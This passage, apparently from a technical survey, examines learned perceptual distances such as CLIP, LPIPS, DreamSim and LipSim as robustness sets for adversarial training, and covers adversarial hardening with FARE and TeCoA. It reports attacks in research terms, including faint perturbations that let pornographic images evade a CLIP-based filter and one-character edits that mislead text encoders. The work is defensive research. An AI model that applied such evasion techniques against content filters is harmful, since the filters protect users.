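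Training without labels didn't solve the problem. Feather and colleagues tested four such networks, including one trained with SimCLR, the contrastive method behind Moayeri and Feizi's distance. People's recognition of the metamers again approached chance at the final stages. Networks that were more accurate on unusual images didn't produce more recognisable metamers either. Across 26 networks, the correlation between recognition and accuracy was −0.16 for ImageNet-C and −0.17 for another such test, neither distinguishable from zero. CLIP's good results on sketches and paintings therefore give no reason to expect its distance to avoid the second error.

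If a distance uses only the last stage, it is almost zero between a photograph and its last-stage metamer. Even a very small robustness set around the fox photograph would then contain an image that looks like noise. Including earlier stages should help, because an image that matches an early stage usually resembles the original. LPIPS includes them, unlike CLIP's distance, which uses only the final embedding, but Kettunen and colleagues' results show that this isn't enough.

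### From noise to a picture of something else

A metamer that looks like noise isn't strictly an invariance error, because people see no other class in it. But the search for an image that matches a fox photograph can also start from a photograph of a coyote. Feather and colleagues mention earlier attacks of this kind, which slightly change a picture of one class until its activations match those of a picture of another. The altered coyote still looks like a coyote, but its learned distance from the fox photograph is small. If the fox's robustness set contains it, a classifier must label a coyote as a fox to meet the requirement.

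Croce and colleagues ran a similar attack on CLIP in a test of pornography detection. They altered pornographic images by up to 8/255 to move their embeddings towards those of 16 harmless pictures, without seeing the detector's collection of labelled examples. The attack raised the share of pornographic images that CLIP ConvNeXt-B matched to a harmless example from 0.2% to 89.0%. For DreamSim, the share rose from 0.2% to 84.0%.

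These numbers show only that the altered images were closer to the harmless images than to any pornographic example, not how close they were. They also show that a faint change can move an image away from pictures people find similar to it and towards pictures they find different. Ghildyal and Liu report a milder version of this for LPIPS, in which they altered the less similar of two patches until it ranked as the more similar.

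The search method also affects how bad the images found in a learned set look. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images found by a gradient-free search. For late layers of ordinary networks, the images from the gradient-free search were further from the originals than the metamers were, yet other networks classified them far more accurately. A learned set may therefore contain many recognisable images alongside the noise. This matters little for adversarial training, because it searches for the images on which the classifier does worst instead of drawing them at random.

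### Predicting which distortions people notice

Experiments with people can also test the linear model's predictions directly. For six photographs, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017, *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*) calculated the changes to which a network was most and least sensitive, which are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In the example with J = diag(10, 0.1), the model predicts that the second change must be 100 times as large as the first for people to notice it. Berardino and colleagues added each change in varying amounts and found the amount at which people could pick out the distorted photograph 75% of the time.

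Ten people took this test for six layers of VGG16, a network trained to classify objects. Its early layers predicted their sensitivity better than its deeper ones did. In the deeper layers, the distortions ranked most noticeable were easier for people to see, but so, in general, were those ranked least noticeable. The network therefore responds least to changes that people can see fairly easily, which is the second error on a small scale.

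Berardino and colleagues then compared models they had fitted to human ratings of distorted pictures. A convolutional network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with ratings of pictures it hadn't trained on, and a simple model of the early visual system, with 12 parameters, reached 0.82. When 19 people viewed the distortions computed from each model, the simple model predicted their sensitivity much better than the convolutional network, which did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16. A model that agrees with people on a fixed set of distortions evidently may not agree with them on distortions computed from the model itself. The study predates CLIP, but the same caution applies to the high scores of CLIP and DreamSim on NIGHTS.

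Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, extended the method to compare many networks at once. They look for two distortions, ε₁ and ε₂, that separate the networks as much as possible:

maximise, over ε₁ and ε₂, the variance across networks of log( d(ε₁) / d(ε₂) )

Here d(ε) = ‖Jε‖ is a network's sensitivity to a distortion ε. This method needs only two distortions in total, rather than two for every network as in Berardino and colleagues' method, so it requires much less testing with people.

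Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to the distortion in textured areas and ResNet-50 to the one in smooth areas. For the fox photograph, a robustness set based on AlexNet would probably restrict changes to the fur more tightly than changes to the snow, and one based on ResNet-50 would probably do the reverse. People usually notice faint patterns more easily on smooth backgrounds, so AlexNet's sensitivity seems to be the opposite of theirs, even though AlexNet gave Laidlaw and colleagues their best distance. This comparison with people is tentative because nobody measured their thresholds for these two distortions. The study did not include CLIP in its main experiments.

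### Attacking the distance and the classifier together

An attacker who must stay within a learned set can exploit both the distance and the classifier. Suppose the set is again ‖Jδ‖ ≤ 1 with J = diag(10, 0.1), and the classifier's loss rises by 1 per unit in the first direction and 0.01 per unit in the second. The largest allowed step is 0.1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, and each raises the loss by 0.1. The best combination of the two raises it by about 0.14. A direction that hardly affects the classifier can therefore be as useful to the attacker as one that affects it strongly, if the distance is insensitive enough to changes in the weaker direction.

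The effect of a change that leaves the features defining the distance unchanged depends on which network measures that distance. If the classifier computes its label only from those features, an attacker can't use such a change to alter the label. But if the classifier labels an image "fox", it will also give that label to every metamer of the image, and training inside the set can't correct this.

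When a separate network computes the distance, the attacker can use changes that affect the classifier but not the distance. Some of these changes may make the fox look like another animal to people. If the classifier then changes its answer, it may well be right, but the attack counts as a success and training penalizes the classifier. Using a separate network also has a benefit, because an invisible change that greatly affects the classifier may move the separate network's features only slightly. The change is then more likely to be in the set, where training can address it.

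The main practical evidence comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose attacks defeated even specially trained classifiers while staying inside a set defined by AlexNet's distance. People didn't notice most of the changes to the images, so most of the changes belonged in the set and exposed weaknesses in the classifiers. The result may not carry over to CLIP, because its short embedding gives an attacker more ways to change an image without changing the embedding much. No published study seems to have tried the attack with CLIP's distance.

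### Combining several distances

Adding a second network can correct the shape of the set if the two networks have different weaknesses. Suppose the second has J = diag(0.1, 10). Adding the squared distances gives

‖J₁δ‖² + ‖J₂δ‖² = 100.01 · (δ₁² + δ₂²)

The combined distance is equally sensitive to both directions, and a bound of 10 allows a step of almost exactly 1 in each, which is where people in the example begin to notice changes. But if the second network had the same weakness as the first, adding it would not change the shape of the allowed set.

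Experiments with metamers suggest that networks often have different weaknesses. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks, which generally couldn't recognise late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. People were also better at recognising the sets of metamers that other networks recognised better.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated metamers that match several networks at once by switching between the networks every few steps, and found that late-layer metamers made this way can look natural and recognisable. Requiring a picture to be close under several distances should therefore exclude much of the noise.

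Combining networks has helped less against the first error. DreamSim combines three encoders, but it scores only 0.5% under attack, compared with 3.6% for its tuned DINO encoder alone. An attacker who knows all three networks can search for one change that misleads the combination. The attack was so effective on each encoder that the differences between them hardly mattered.

Kettunen and colleagues' E-LPIPS distance applies the same random transformation to both images, measures LPIPS between them, and averages over many such transformations. These include shifts, mirroring, swapped colour channels, changes of brightness and reductions in size. E-LPIPS also compares more layers than LPIPS does, including the pixels themselves, and randomly switches off 1% of the activations.

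This made both attacks much less effective, even though the attacker knew about the transformations and averaged over them too. In the search for different pictures at a small distance, the pictures found were 3.0 times as far from the originals as the noisy copies were, compared with 16.2 times for LPIPS with VGG. In the search for small changes with a large distance, the distance reached 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs, compared with 3.12 times for LPIPS with VGG. Agreement with human judgments on BAPPS was 69.2%, about the same as for LPIPS.

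E-LPIPS placed an altered photograph 63% as far from the original as an unrelated one, which is still a serious error if people can't see the change. Kettunen and colleagues say the change was more visible than in the attack on LPIPS, but they have no human data to support this. Ghildyal and Liu's transferred patches also reversed 33% of E-LPIPS's correct judgements.

It is unclear whether random transformations would help CLIP's distance as much. They have failed to protect classifiers, and Kettunen and colleagues think they work for LPIPS because an attacker has to control the activations in all its layers, not just the output. CLIP's distance depends only on the output. The method also brings back some hand-written rules, because Kettunen and colleagues had to choose the transformations and their ranges. When they added the transformations one group at a time, each group made the first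 attack less effective. The colour changes alone reduced its reach from 10.8 to 6.3 times the distance of the noisy copies.

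## Hardening CLIP and its distance with pixel-bounded training

E-LPIPS averages over hand-chosen transformations but leaves the network unchanged. Several groups have used adversarial training to harden CLIP and other encoders themselves against perturbations within a pixel ball. For CLIP, this made the distance much harder to attack and brought it closer to human judgement on unaltered images.

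### Two ways to fine-tune the image encoder

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2023. It leaves CLIP's text encoder alone and fine-tunes the image encoder on ImageNet. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write its loss for an image x of class y as

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp(f_y(x + δ)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x + δ)) )

where fₖ is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of the sentence for class k, such as "A photo of a red fox". The attack looks for the change that makes the fox's own sentence fit worst compared with the other 999. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the sentence fits the attacked image again. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), Mao and colleagues chose this loss because ordinary adversarial training destroys the match between images and text on which zero-shot classification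 depends.

Their original experiments used a very small ball (ε = 1/255) and attacks of only two steps, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results with ten-step attacks and two passes through the data.

They also found two faults in the loss. It compares images only with ImageNet's 1,000 sentences, so training can move an image closer to or further from any other sentence without a penalty. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so training can change the length freely. Changing the length doesn't affect zero-shot labels, but it can cause errors in a system such as LLaVA, whose language model takes the embedding itself as input.

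Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. Let φ₀ be the original image encoder, which stays fixed, and φ the copy being trained. The loss for an image x is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

The attack alters a photograph within the pixel ball to move its new embedding as far as possible from the one ordinary CLIP gave the unaltered photograph, and training then reduces that distance. The encoder can't satisfy this loss by giving every picture the same embedding, because each photograph has its own target. In effect, FARE trains the encoder so that the learned distance between the original and every image in the pixel ball is small.

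Schlarmann and colleagues prove that preserving the embedding also preserves its similarity to any text t:

|cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ₀(x), t)| ≤ 2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

Suppose the fox's original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.05. No similarity can change by more than 0.01, so the fox's lead of 0.03 over the coyote shrinks to 0.01 at worst and the label stays the same. The inequality holds for any two vectors, so it also covers an attacked image whose embedding moves by 0.05. But it doesn't certify the classifier, because an attack only gives a lower bound on how far an embedding can move.

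Both methods are cheap. Two passes through ImageNet with ten-step attacks take about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

### R-LPIPS and a distance with a proof

Ghazanfari and colleagues had already hardened other distances. For R-LPIPS, they adversarially trained LPIPS on the human judgements in BAPPS. For LipSim, they built a network whose distance is provably robust.

LipSim's network f is *1-Lipschitz*, which means that its output never moves further than its input:

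‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

Every layer has this property by construction, so the whole chain has it too. The proof also requires embeddings of length 1. The network's last step shortens longer embeddings to that length, which can't push two of them further apart. Stretching short embeddings could push them apart, so the network first adds a constant vector to make the embeddings longer, and returns no answer if one is still too short. This never happened on NIGHTS.

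Suppose people consider alternative x₀ closer to the reference x than alternative x₁. LipSim measures distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so the margin by which it agrees with them is

M = d(x, x₁) − d(x, x₀) = f(x) · ( f(x₀) − f(x₁) )

Changing x by δ moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖₂, so M changes by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the length of f(x₀) − f(x₁). The ranking therefore can't flip for any change shorter than

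R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

If the two distances are 0.20 and 0.35, and the alternatives' embeddings are 0.5 apart, then R = 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph with values from 0 to 1, an attacker could change about 5,900 of the 150,528 values by one level each before the change reached that length.

Since f(x) has length 1, R can't be greater than 1. Changing every value by one level is a change of length 1.5, so this proof can't cover even the ℓ∞ ball at 1/255. It covers an ℓ2 ball, which is itself hand-specified. The proof also addresses only one of the two ways a distance can fail. A network that gave every picture the same embedding would also be 1-Lipschitz, and it would place the goldfinch and the pineapple at distance zero. LipSim's agreement with people has to come from its training. *LipSim* describes two stages, in which the network first learns to imitate DreamSim's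 embeddings on ImageNet and then trains on NIGHTS with a loss that rewards large margins.

### Closer agreement with people

Croce and colleagues applied TeCoA and FARE to several CLIP models, and FARE to DINO, with ε = 4/255. They then attacked the reference image in each triplet within an ℓ∞ ball of that radius or an ℓ2 ball of radius 3. The table shows each model's agreement with people and includes the LipSim version that best withstood these attacks on NIGHTS.

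| Distance | NIGHTS, no attack | BAPPS, no attack | NIGHTS, ℓ∞ | BAPPS, ℓ∞ | NIGHTS, ℓ2 | BAPPS, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| with FARE | 90.6% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 19.3% | 65.5% | 8.7% |
| with TeCoA | 91.9% | 74.0% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 77.1% | 19.6% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 71.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| with FARE | 90.9% | 74.4% | 72.2% | 23.7% | 73.2% | 18.2% |
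| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 72.8% | 16.2% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 12.3% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 73.1% | 32.8% | 5.8% | 53.1% | 15.1% |

The gain on unattacked images is surprising because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on them. It appeared for every encoder tested and on both datasets. It also extended to kinds of object not in ImageNet, where FARE raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on NIGHTS triplets from 83.5% to 90.0%.

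The robustness on NIGHTS is more credible than that of the test-time defences because these attacks used the hardened network's own gradients. For the ConvNeXt-B model hardened with FARE, raising the number of attack steps from 100 to 1,000 left ℓ∞ accuracy at 74.3% and lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 66.1% to 65.6%. An attack that didn't rely on gradients found no further errors.

Robustness is much weaker on BAPPS, where every attacked score is below the 50% expected from random guessing. This is probably because both alternatives are altered versions of the same small patch, so their distances from the reference are often nearly equal. Under ℓ∞ attack, the TeCoA model scored 10.2% on video frames filled in by software, which differ only subtly, and 45.4% on the outputs of restoration networks. A robustness set with its boundary near the threshold of visibility would depend on these fine comparisons.

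The ℓ2 results show that some robustness carries over to a ball that training didn't use, but this ball overlaps heavily with the training ball, and both contain pixel noise. Croce and colleagues did not attack the distances with spatial shifts or recolouring, so their results don't show whether hardening helps against other kinds of change.

### Why hardening might improve the distance

Croce and colleagues hypothesise that training against pixel attacks suppresses non-robust features, which faint noise can control, and emphasises robust ones, which it can't easily change. The robust features probably have more to do with what a picture shows. As indirect evidence, they cite studies in which robust classifiers relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do.

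A toy case shows how FARE's loss could do this. Suppose a feature is s = +1 in some pictures and −1 in others, and an attack can shift it by up to a. The original encoder outputs s. The new encoder may only rescale the attacked feature by a weight w between 0 and 1. Its largest squared error is

( 1 − w + w · a )²

The best weight is 1 if a is below 1, so the encoder keeps the feature in full, and 0 if a is above 1, so the encoder drops it. The radius ε matters because it determines a. Real encoders can do more than rescale features, but the example is consistent with how FARE improves agreement on NIGHTS. If FARE's loss reached zero, the new encoder would embed unaltered images exactly as the old one did, and agreement would stay at 85.1%. The improvement must therefore come from the parts of CLIP's embedding that FARE fails to preserve.

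More exposure to ImageNet can't explain FARE's gain by itself, because with ε = 0 the loss would be zero from the start and training would change nothing. The extra exposure could explain some of TeCoA's gain, because TeCoA also learns from ImageNet's labels. Croce and colleagues don't report a comparison with encoders trained on images with random noise of the same size. That comparison would show whether the worst-case search is necessary.

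Results from tuning on human judgements give the hypothesis some support. After tuning on NIGHTS, ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 94.5% accuracy and the FARE version 95.7%, so the gap shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2. Hardening and tuning may therefore correct the same fault, which is that CLIP's distance gives too little weight to information people use. The tuning involved no attacks, yet it raised the FARE version's accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 71.5% to 80.9%.

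The distance improves mostly in matching human judgments of how pictures look, including pose and colour. This doesn't necessarily make it better at separating categories such as foxes and coyotes. On the odd-one-out test, which depends on categories, ConvNeXt-B scored 50.7% before hardening, 51.2% with FARE and 48.1% with TeCoA.

### Whether different pictures still count as close

Both losses directly address faint changes that move an embedding too far. They also seem to make the opposite failure less common, in which pictures that look different have nearly the same embedding. When Croce and colleagues searched for an image matching a photograph's embedding, ordinary CLIP produced noise, but the hardened versions produced recognisable pictures with roughly the right subjects, colours and layout. Starting the search from different noise produced slightly shifted or mirrored versions, which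 people would also consider similar.

They checked 100 such reconstructions with other encoders. Reconstructions from ordinary CLIP had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.99 when measured by CLIP itself, but only 0.07 when measured by DINO. For reconstructions from the FARE version, the DINO average was 0.43. No people judged these images, and a search that starts from grey noise may miss images that one starting from a coyote would find.

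The test with pornographic images does start from a picture of something else. The detector gives each picture the label of the closest of 1,500 stored examples, which the attacker can't see. With ordinary CLIP ConvNeXt-B, it caught 91.6% of pornographic images before the attack and 4.2% after changes within 8/255. With FARE, it caught 92.2% before and 75.0% after. The detection rate fell from 95.6% to 5.4% with DreamSim, and from 65.8% to 26.2% with LipSim.

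The remaining weaknesses are serious for a filter. With FARE, 18.6% of the attacked images passed as harmless, and an attacker who knew the stored examples might do better. An attack also made the detector label 34.2% of harmless pictures as pornographic.

This test also shows that a higher score on NIGHTS doesn't make a distance more useful elsewhere. TeCoA's ViT-B/16 matches human judgments on NIGHTS more often than FARE's, but it detected only 32.2% of unattacked pornographic images, while FARE's detected 94.8%. TeCoA was trained on the names of ImageNet's classes, and these images are far from anything in ImageNet.

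Landmark search gives the clearest measure of how far an attack can still move the embeddings. On the easier set of Paris photographs, an attack within 4/255 cut ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16's precision from 74.3 to 2.8, but cut precision with FARE only from 59.7 to 55.9. Hardening almost removed the effect of the attack, but it lowered precision on unaltered photographs by about 15 points.

### What hardening costs

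Zero-shot classification suffers too. The table shows ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet and its average over 13 other datasets, as Croce and colleagues report them.

| Encoder | ImageNet, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | Others, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| with FARE | 61.2% | 38.9% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 39.2% | 23.5% |
| with TeCoA | 64.0% | 47.9% | 31.9% | 51.5% | 38.4% | 26.4% |

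FARE lowers clean accuracy by about nine points on ImageNet and 15 on other datasets, while TeCoA lowers it by six and 20. The difference fits the criticism that TeCoA protects only the classes it trained on. Both models still misclassify most images attacked at the radius used in training.

Hardening seems to reduce accuracy less in larger encoders. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE at 2/255 to ViT-H/14, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 76.8%. Its accuracy under attack at that radius was 48.4%. The smaller radius may partly explain the small drop in clean accuracy. The drop is probably larger on other pictures, because FARE training used ImageNet photographs.

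Hardening CLIP's encoder also lowers the quality of systems that use it. Schlarmann and colleagues put hardened ViT-L/14 encoders into LLaVA without retraining anything else. LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks fell from 76.2 to 65.0 with FARE at 4/255, and to 55.2 with TeCoA. Under attack at that radius, LLaVA scored 1.0 with the original encoder, 26.3 with FARE and 24.0 with TeCoA.

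Hardening may also undo some of CLIP's robustness to natural changes. The 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues included four encoders hardened with FARE and two with TeCoA. As a group, these matched ordinary CLIP fairly closely on ImageNet but did worse on most tests of natural variation. On ImageNet-A they scored 34.17%, below ordinary CLIP. When objects carried misleading written labels, heat maps of the image regions that influenced the answers were smoother for the hardened models but still centred on the writing.

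Jia and colleagues conclude that training against synthetic changes doesn't carry over to natural ones and can even make models more vulnerable to them. Fine-tuning on ImageNet also lowers effective robustness, even without attacks, so the audit can't separate that effect from their explanation. Grouping the FARE and TeCoA models also hides any difference between them. Still, a classifier that encounters odd photographs more often than attackers could be worse off after hardening.

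### Web data and the text encoder

If ImageNet is too narrow, hardening on web data should help. AdvFLYP does this on a small scale. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as contrastive adversarial fine-tuning on image-text pairs from the web. AdvFLYP also keeps the fine-tuned model's embeddings and predictions close to those of the original.

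Adversarial pre-training goes further by attacking the images throughout CLIP's training. This avoids having to repair an embedding that already depends on fragile features, and exposes the model to many more kinds of picture. A ten-step attack adds about ten passes through the network to each training pass, so matching CLIP's original schedule would take roughly 11 times the computation. Shorter attacks or smaller images would reduce this. Even at a larger scale, training would still need a hand-specified set, because the loss requires a rule about which altered fox photographs must match the caption "a fox in the snow", and more captions wouldn't determine the radius of allowed pixel changes.

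Work on the text encoder shows what happens when that rule is badly chosen. Abad Rocamora and colleagues hardened the encoder with the same kind of loss as FARE, so that a sentence with a typing error keeps the embedding of the correct sentence. Their robustness set allows one inserted, deleted or replaced character. The attack finds a harmful edit quickly by trying a space at each of 50 random positions, then trying 50 random characters at the most damaging position.

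Changing one character can turn "fox" into "box", and a model that ignores this change makes an invariance error. The researchers therefore added a rule against edits that create a new English word. Without the rule, training lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%, because the text encoder also embeds the class names. With the rule, a ViT-L/14 model with both encoders hardened scored 72.6%. After the worst edit found, it sorted 63.2% of news articles by topic correctly, compared with 44.7% for ordinary CLIP. The researchers did not test attacks on an image and its text together.

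Learned similarity had already worked poorly in this field. Attacks that replace whole words often accept only replacements with similar embeddings, which amounts to a learned robustness set. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose the hand-written rule about characters because, in a study they cite, 56.5% of word-replacement attacks still changed the meaning.

### Whether the hand-written rule is only a seed

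In images, too, hand-specified sets and learned distances have so far worked best together. Training CLIP under a crude rule, that no pixel value may change by more than four levels, made its distance harder to attack and closer to human judgement. Addepalli and colleagues had earlier done the reverse, using a hardened network's distance to sort the images inside a pixel ball. Neither result supports replacing hand-specified sets altogether.

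Supporters of the explicit form could reply that the rule is only a small starting point. It takes up 0.2% of the computation and covers only tiny changes to pixels, yet the hardened distance better matches human judgements of pose, colour and the number of objects. Ordinary CLIP already depended on one hand-written rule, the random crop, and nobody thinks that refutes learning from the web. On this view, people would write one rule that everybody accepts and leave rotation, fog and recolouring to the encoder.

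This is a fair reading of the NIGHTS results, but the attacks tested so far are too close to the seed to confirm it. Researchers could test it by hardening copies of the same encoder with different seeds, such as a smaller ball, small rotations or limited recolouring. If the distances agreed with one another and with human judgments on changes that none of the seeds contained, the choice of seed would matter little. If each distance were reliable only near its own seed, people would still have to write the whole list.

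A more direct test would be to train a separate classifier within a set defined by the hardened CLIP distance, then attack it with the five hand-specified attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues used. If the hardened distance adds much to its seed, the new classifier should come close to or exceed the 32.5% accuracy that their best network kept under all five. People would also need to look at the images the attack finds inside the set, since the set around the fox could include recognisable coyotes and still produce a good score on small changes.

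## Whether a correct distance is easier to build than a correct classifier

If the distance that defines the fox's set matched people's labels exactly, nobody would need to search the set for coyotes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. But a robustness set requires much less than an exact match. If it required one, the explicit form would only replace one unsolved problem with another.

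### The lemma and its proof

Let O(x) again be the label people give to image x. A distance is *aligned* with these labels if, for every image x, every image x₁ with the same label and every image x₂ with a different label,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Every fox must therefore be closer to every other fox than to any coyote, whatever the pose, light or background.

With one labelled example of each class, we can turn an aligned distance into a classifier by giving each new image the label of its nearest example. If the new image shows a fox, only the fox example has the same label, so by the definition it is the nearest and the classifier is right. This works for every image in which people see one of the classes.

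To turn a perfect classifier f into an aligned distance, let dist(x, x') be 0 if f(x) = f(x') and 1 otherwise. Since f always agrees with people, two images are at distance 0 exactly when people give them the same label.

Here are made-up distances between four photographs:

| | Fox in snow | Fox close up | Coyote in snow | Coyote close up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in snow | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
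| Fox close up | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Coyote in snow | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Coyote close up | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

In every row, the other photograph of the same animal is closer than both photographs of the other animal, so the distance is aligned. If the two close-ups are the labelled examples, the fox in snow is 0.3 from the fox and 0.6 from the coyote, so it gets the right label. Suppose instead that the two snow scenes look so similar that they are 0.2 apart rather than 0.5. The distance is then no longer aligned. If the labelled examples are the fox close-up and the coyote in snow, the fox in snow is 0.3 from the fox but only 0.2 from the coyote, so it gets the wrong label.

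People might well find the two snow scenes more alike than the two foxes and still name both animals correctly. Human judgements of overall likeness are therefore probably not aligned either, and a distance that copied them perfectly would also fail the definition. The lemma rules out an easy route to alignment, but a distance can match human perception without being aligned.

### What a robustness set requires

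A robustness set only has to sort the images near x. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the furthest harmless change that the developer wants to cover, and ε*(x) the distance to the nearest image of another class. A single ε works for all the training images if

max over x of r(x) ≤ ε < min over x of ε*(x)

Suppose brightened and shifted copies of each photograph, including the fox in snow, are at most 0.05 from the original. Then ε = 0.1 covers those copies and excludes the coyote at 0.2, even though the distance isn't aligned. Such a distance also doesn't provide a classifier, because a new photograph of a fox would usually be further than 0.1 from every labelled photograph, and the distance wouldn't reliably indicate its label.

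The distance's task is also easier than the classifier's because the distance is computed from both the original and the altered image, while a classifier in use receives only the altered one. The original's label is known during training, so the distance only needs to reflect whether the change has removed the fox. An attacker can still search for changes that the distance measures incorrectly.

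Conversely, alignment wouldn't guarantee that a single ε works for every image, because, like 2AFC, it only compares distances from the same image. For example, foxes could be 0.1 from one another and 0.3 from coyotes, while trucks were up to 0.5 from one another and 2 from any animal. Covering all the trucks would require an ε of at least 0.5, which would put coyotes in the foxes' sets.

The upper limit on ε is easy to meet. With ε = 0, the set contains only the original image, and a ball that lets each pixel change by one level will rarely contain another class. It is harder to cover useful changes as well. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how large an ℓ2 ball around a photograph must be before it contains images that people see as other animals. They used a ResNet-50, adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of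 3, to compute changes to photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. People recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people tolerate random changes up to a length of about 30. But changes of that length computed from the hardened network made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The effect of these aimed changes first exceeded 10% at a length of about 9. Changes computed from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people.

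An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the brighter goldfinch, at a distance of 19.8, may therefore also contain images that people often assign to another class. Gaziv and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds on people's sensitivity, because a network more like human vision might find smaller changes that alter how people classify an image.

The right radius also varies between photographs. Addepalli and colleagues judged that low-contrast images change class within smaller pixel balls than high-contrast ones, so any single ε is too small for some images or too large for others. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on a CIFAR-100 model at the standard radius of 8/255 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw. This observation was informal, but it agrees with Bartoldson and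 colleagues' finding of invalid images on CIFAR-10.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a more general limit. However all n-by-n images are sorted into classes, changes of ℓ2 length on the order of √n can move nearly all the images in every class but one into another class. The typical distance between photographs grows in proportion to n, so these changes are relatively small at high resolution. The theorem also applies to human labels. But "nearly all" is a proportion of all possible images, including vast numbers in which a fox is barely visible through noise, so the theorem may have little bearing on clear photographs.

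### Whether an approximate distance can still help

The lemma concerns exact alignment, but a distance that is often wrong may still help developers. Addepalli and colleagues tested this by removing LPIPS from their training method and changing nothing else. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under attacks that use the network's gradients.

| Network | LPIPS in training | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
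|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | yes | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |
| ResNet-18 | no | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | yes | 85.32% | 58.48% | 26.93% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | no | 83.47% | 57.58% | 27.21% |

Using LPIPS improved accuracy by almost two points on unaltered images and by almost one point on images attacked at radius 8/255. It lowered accuracy slightly at 16/255, but some of the attacked images at that radius partly resemble another class, so a lower score there isn't necessarily worse. Under Square, a random-search attack that tends not to change which class people see, accuracy with and without LPIPS differed by less than 0.3 points.

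The distance came from a running average of the network in training, which correctly classified only about half of the images attacked at 8/255. An imperfect classifier can therefore supply a distance that helps improve that same classifier. But the gains are small, and the distance still depended on pixel-bounded training.

### One model as both classifier and set

If CLIP supplies both the labels and the distance, a robustness test can miss its mistakes. An invisible change that moves the fox image's embedding far enough for CLIP to label it "coyote" may also move the image out of the robustness set, so the test doesn't count the error. If someone paints a cat over the fox and the embedding hardly moves, CLIP's unchanged label counts as correct. In both cases, CLIP could have perfect robust accuracy even though its labels differ from the ones people would give.

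A set with a larger radius would reveal some errors, because the embedding could cross the boundary between labels before it left the set. But CLIP's distances would still determine which errors could count. No published study seems to have tested one CLIP model as both the classifier and the distance measure.

A distance computed by another network would expose the errors that the two networks don't share. However, DreamSim's near-zero score under attack shows that one change can mislead several networks at once.

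Human labels provide evidence from outside the networks, but people can label only a small sample. Labelling the 500 million training samples behind Bartoldson and colleagues' best network would take one person about 48 years without a break, at three seconds each. People can instead audit a random sample of the images an attack produces. If they label 300 and none has changed class, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the images the attack produces have changed class. This result holds only for that attack on that network, so people would have to repeat the audit after further training.

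Addepalli and colleagues use the network's own answers in place of human labels. This is partly circular, but it is plausible because strong attacks on networks hardened against attack often change what people see too. We can't assume the same of attacks on ordinary CLIP.

### Which human judgement to copy

People can judge whether two images look identical, how alike they are, or whether they count as the same for some purpose. Each judgement leads to a different robustness set.

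Laidlaw and colleagues' ideal set depends on the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change people can detect. Defining the set this way needs no class labels and little knowledge of the task, but the set excludes the visibly brighter fox. The threshold depends on how researchers measure it. Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants both the original and the altered image. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) instead showed 330 people single images, with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels, and asked whether each had been altered. People who can't see the original will probably miss more changes, so the second method should lead to a larger set.

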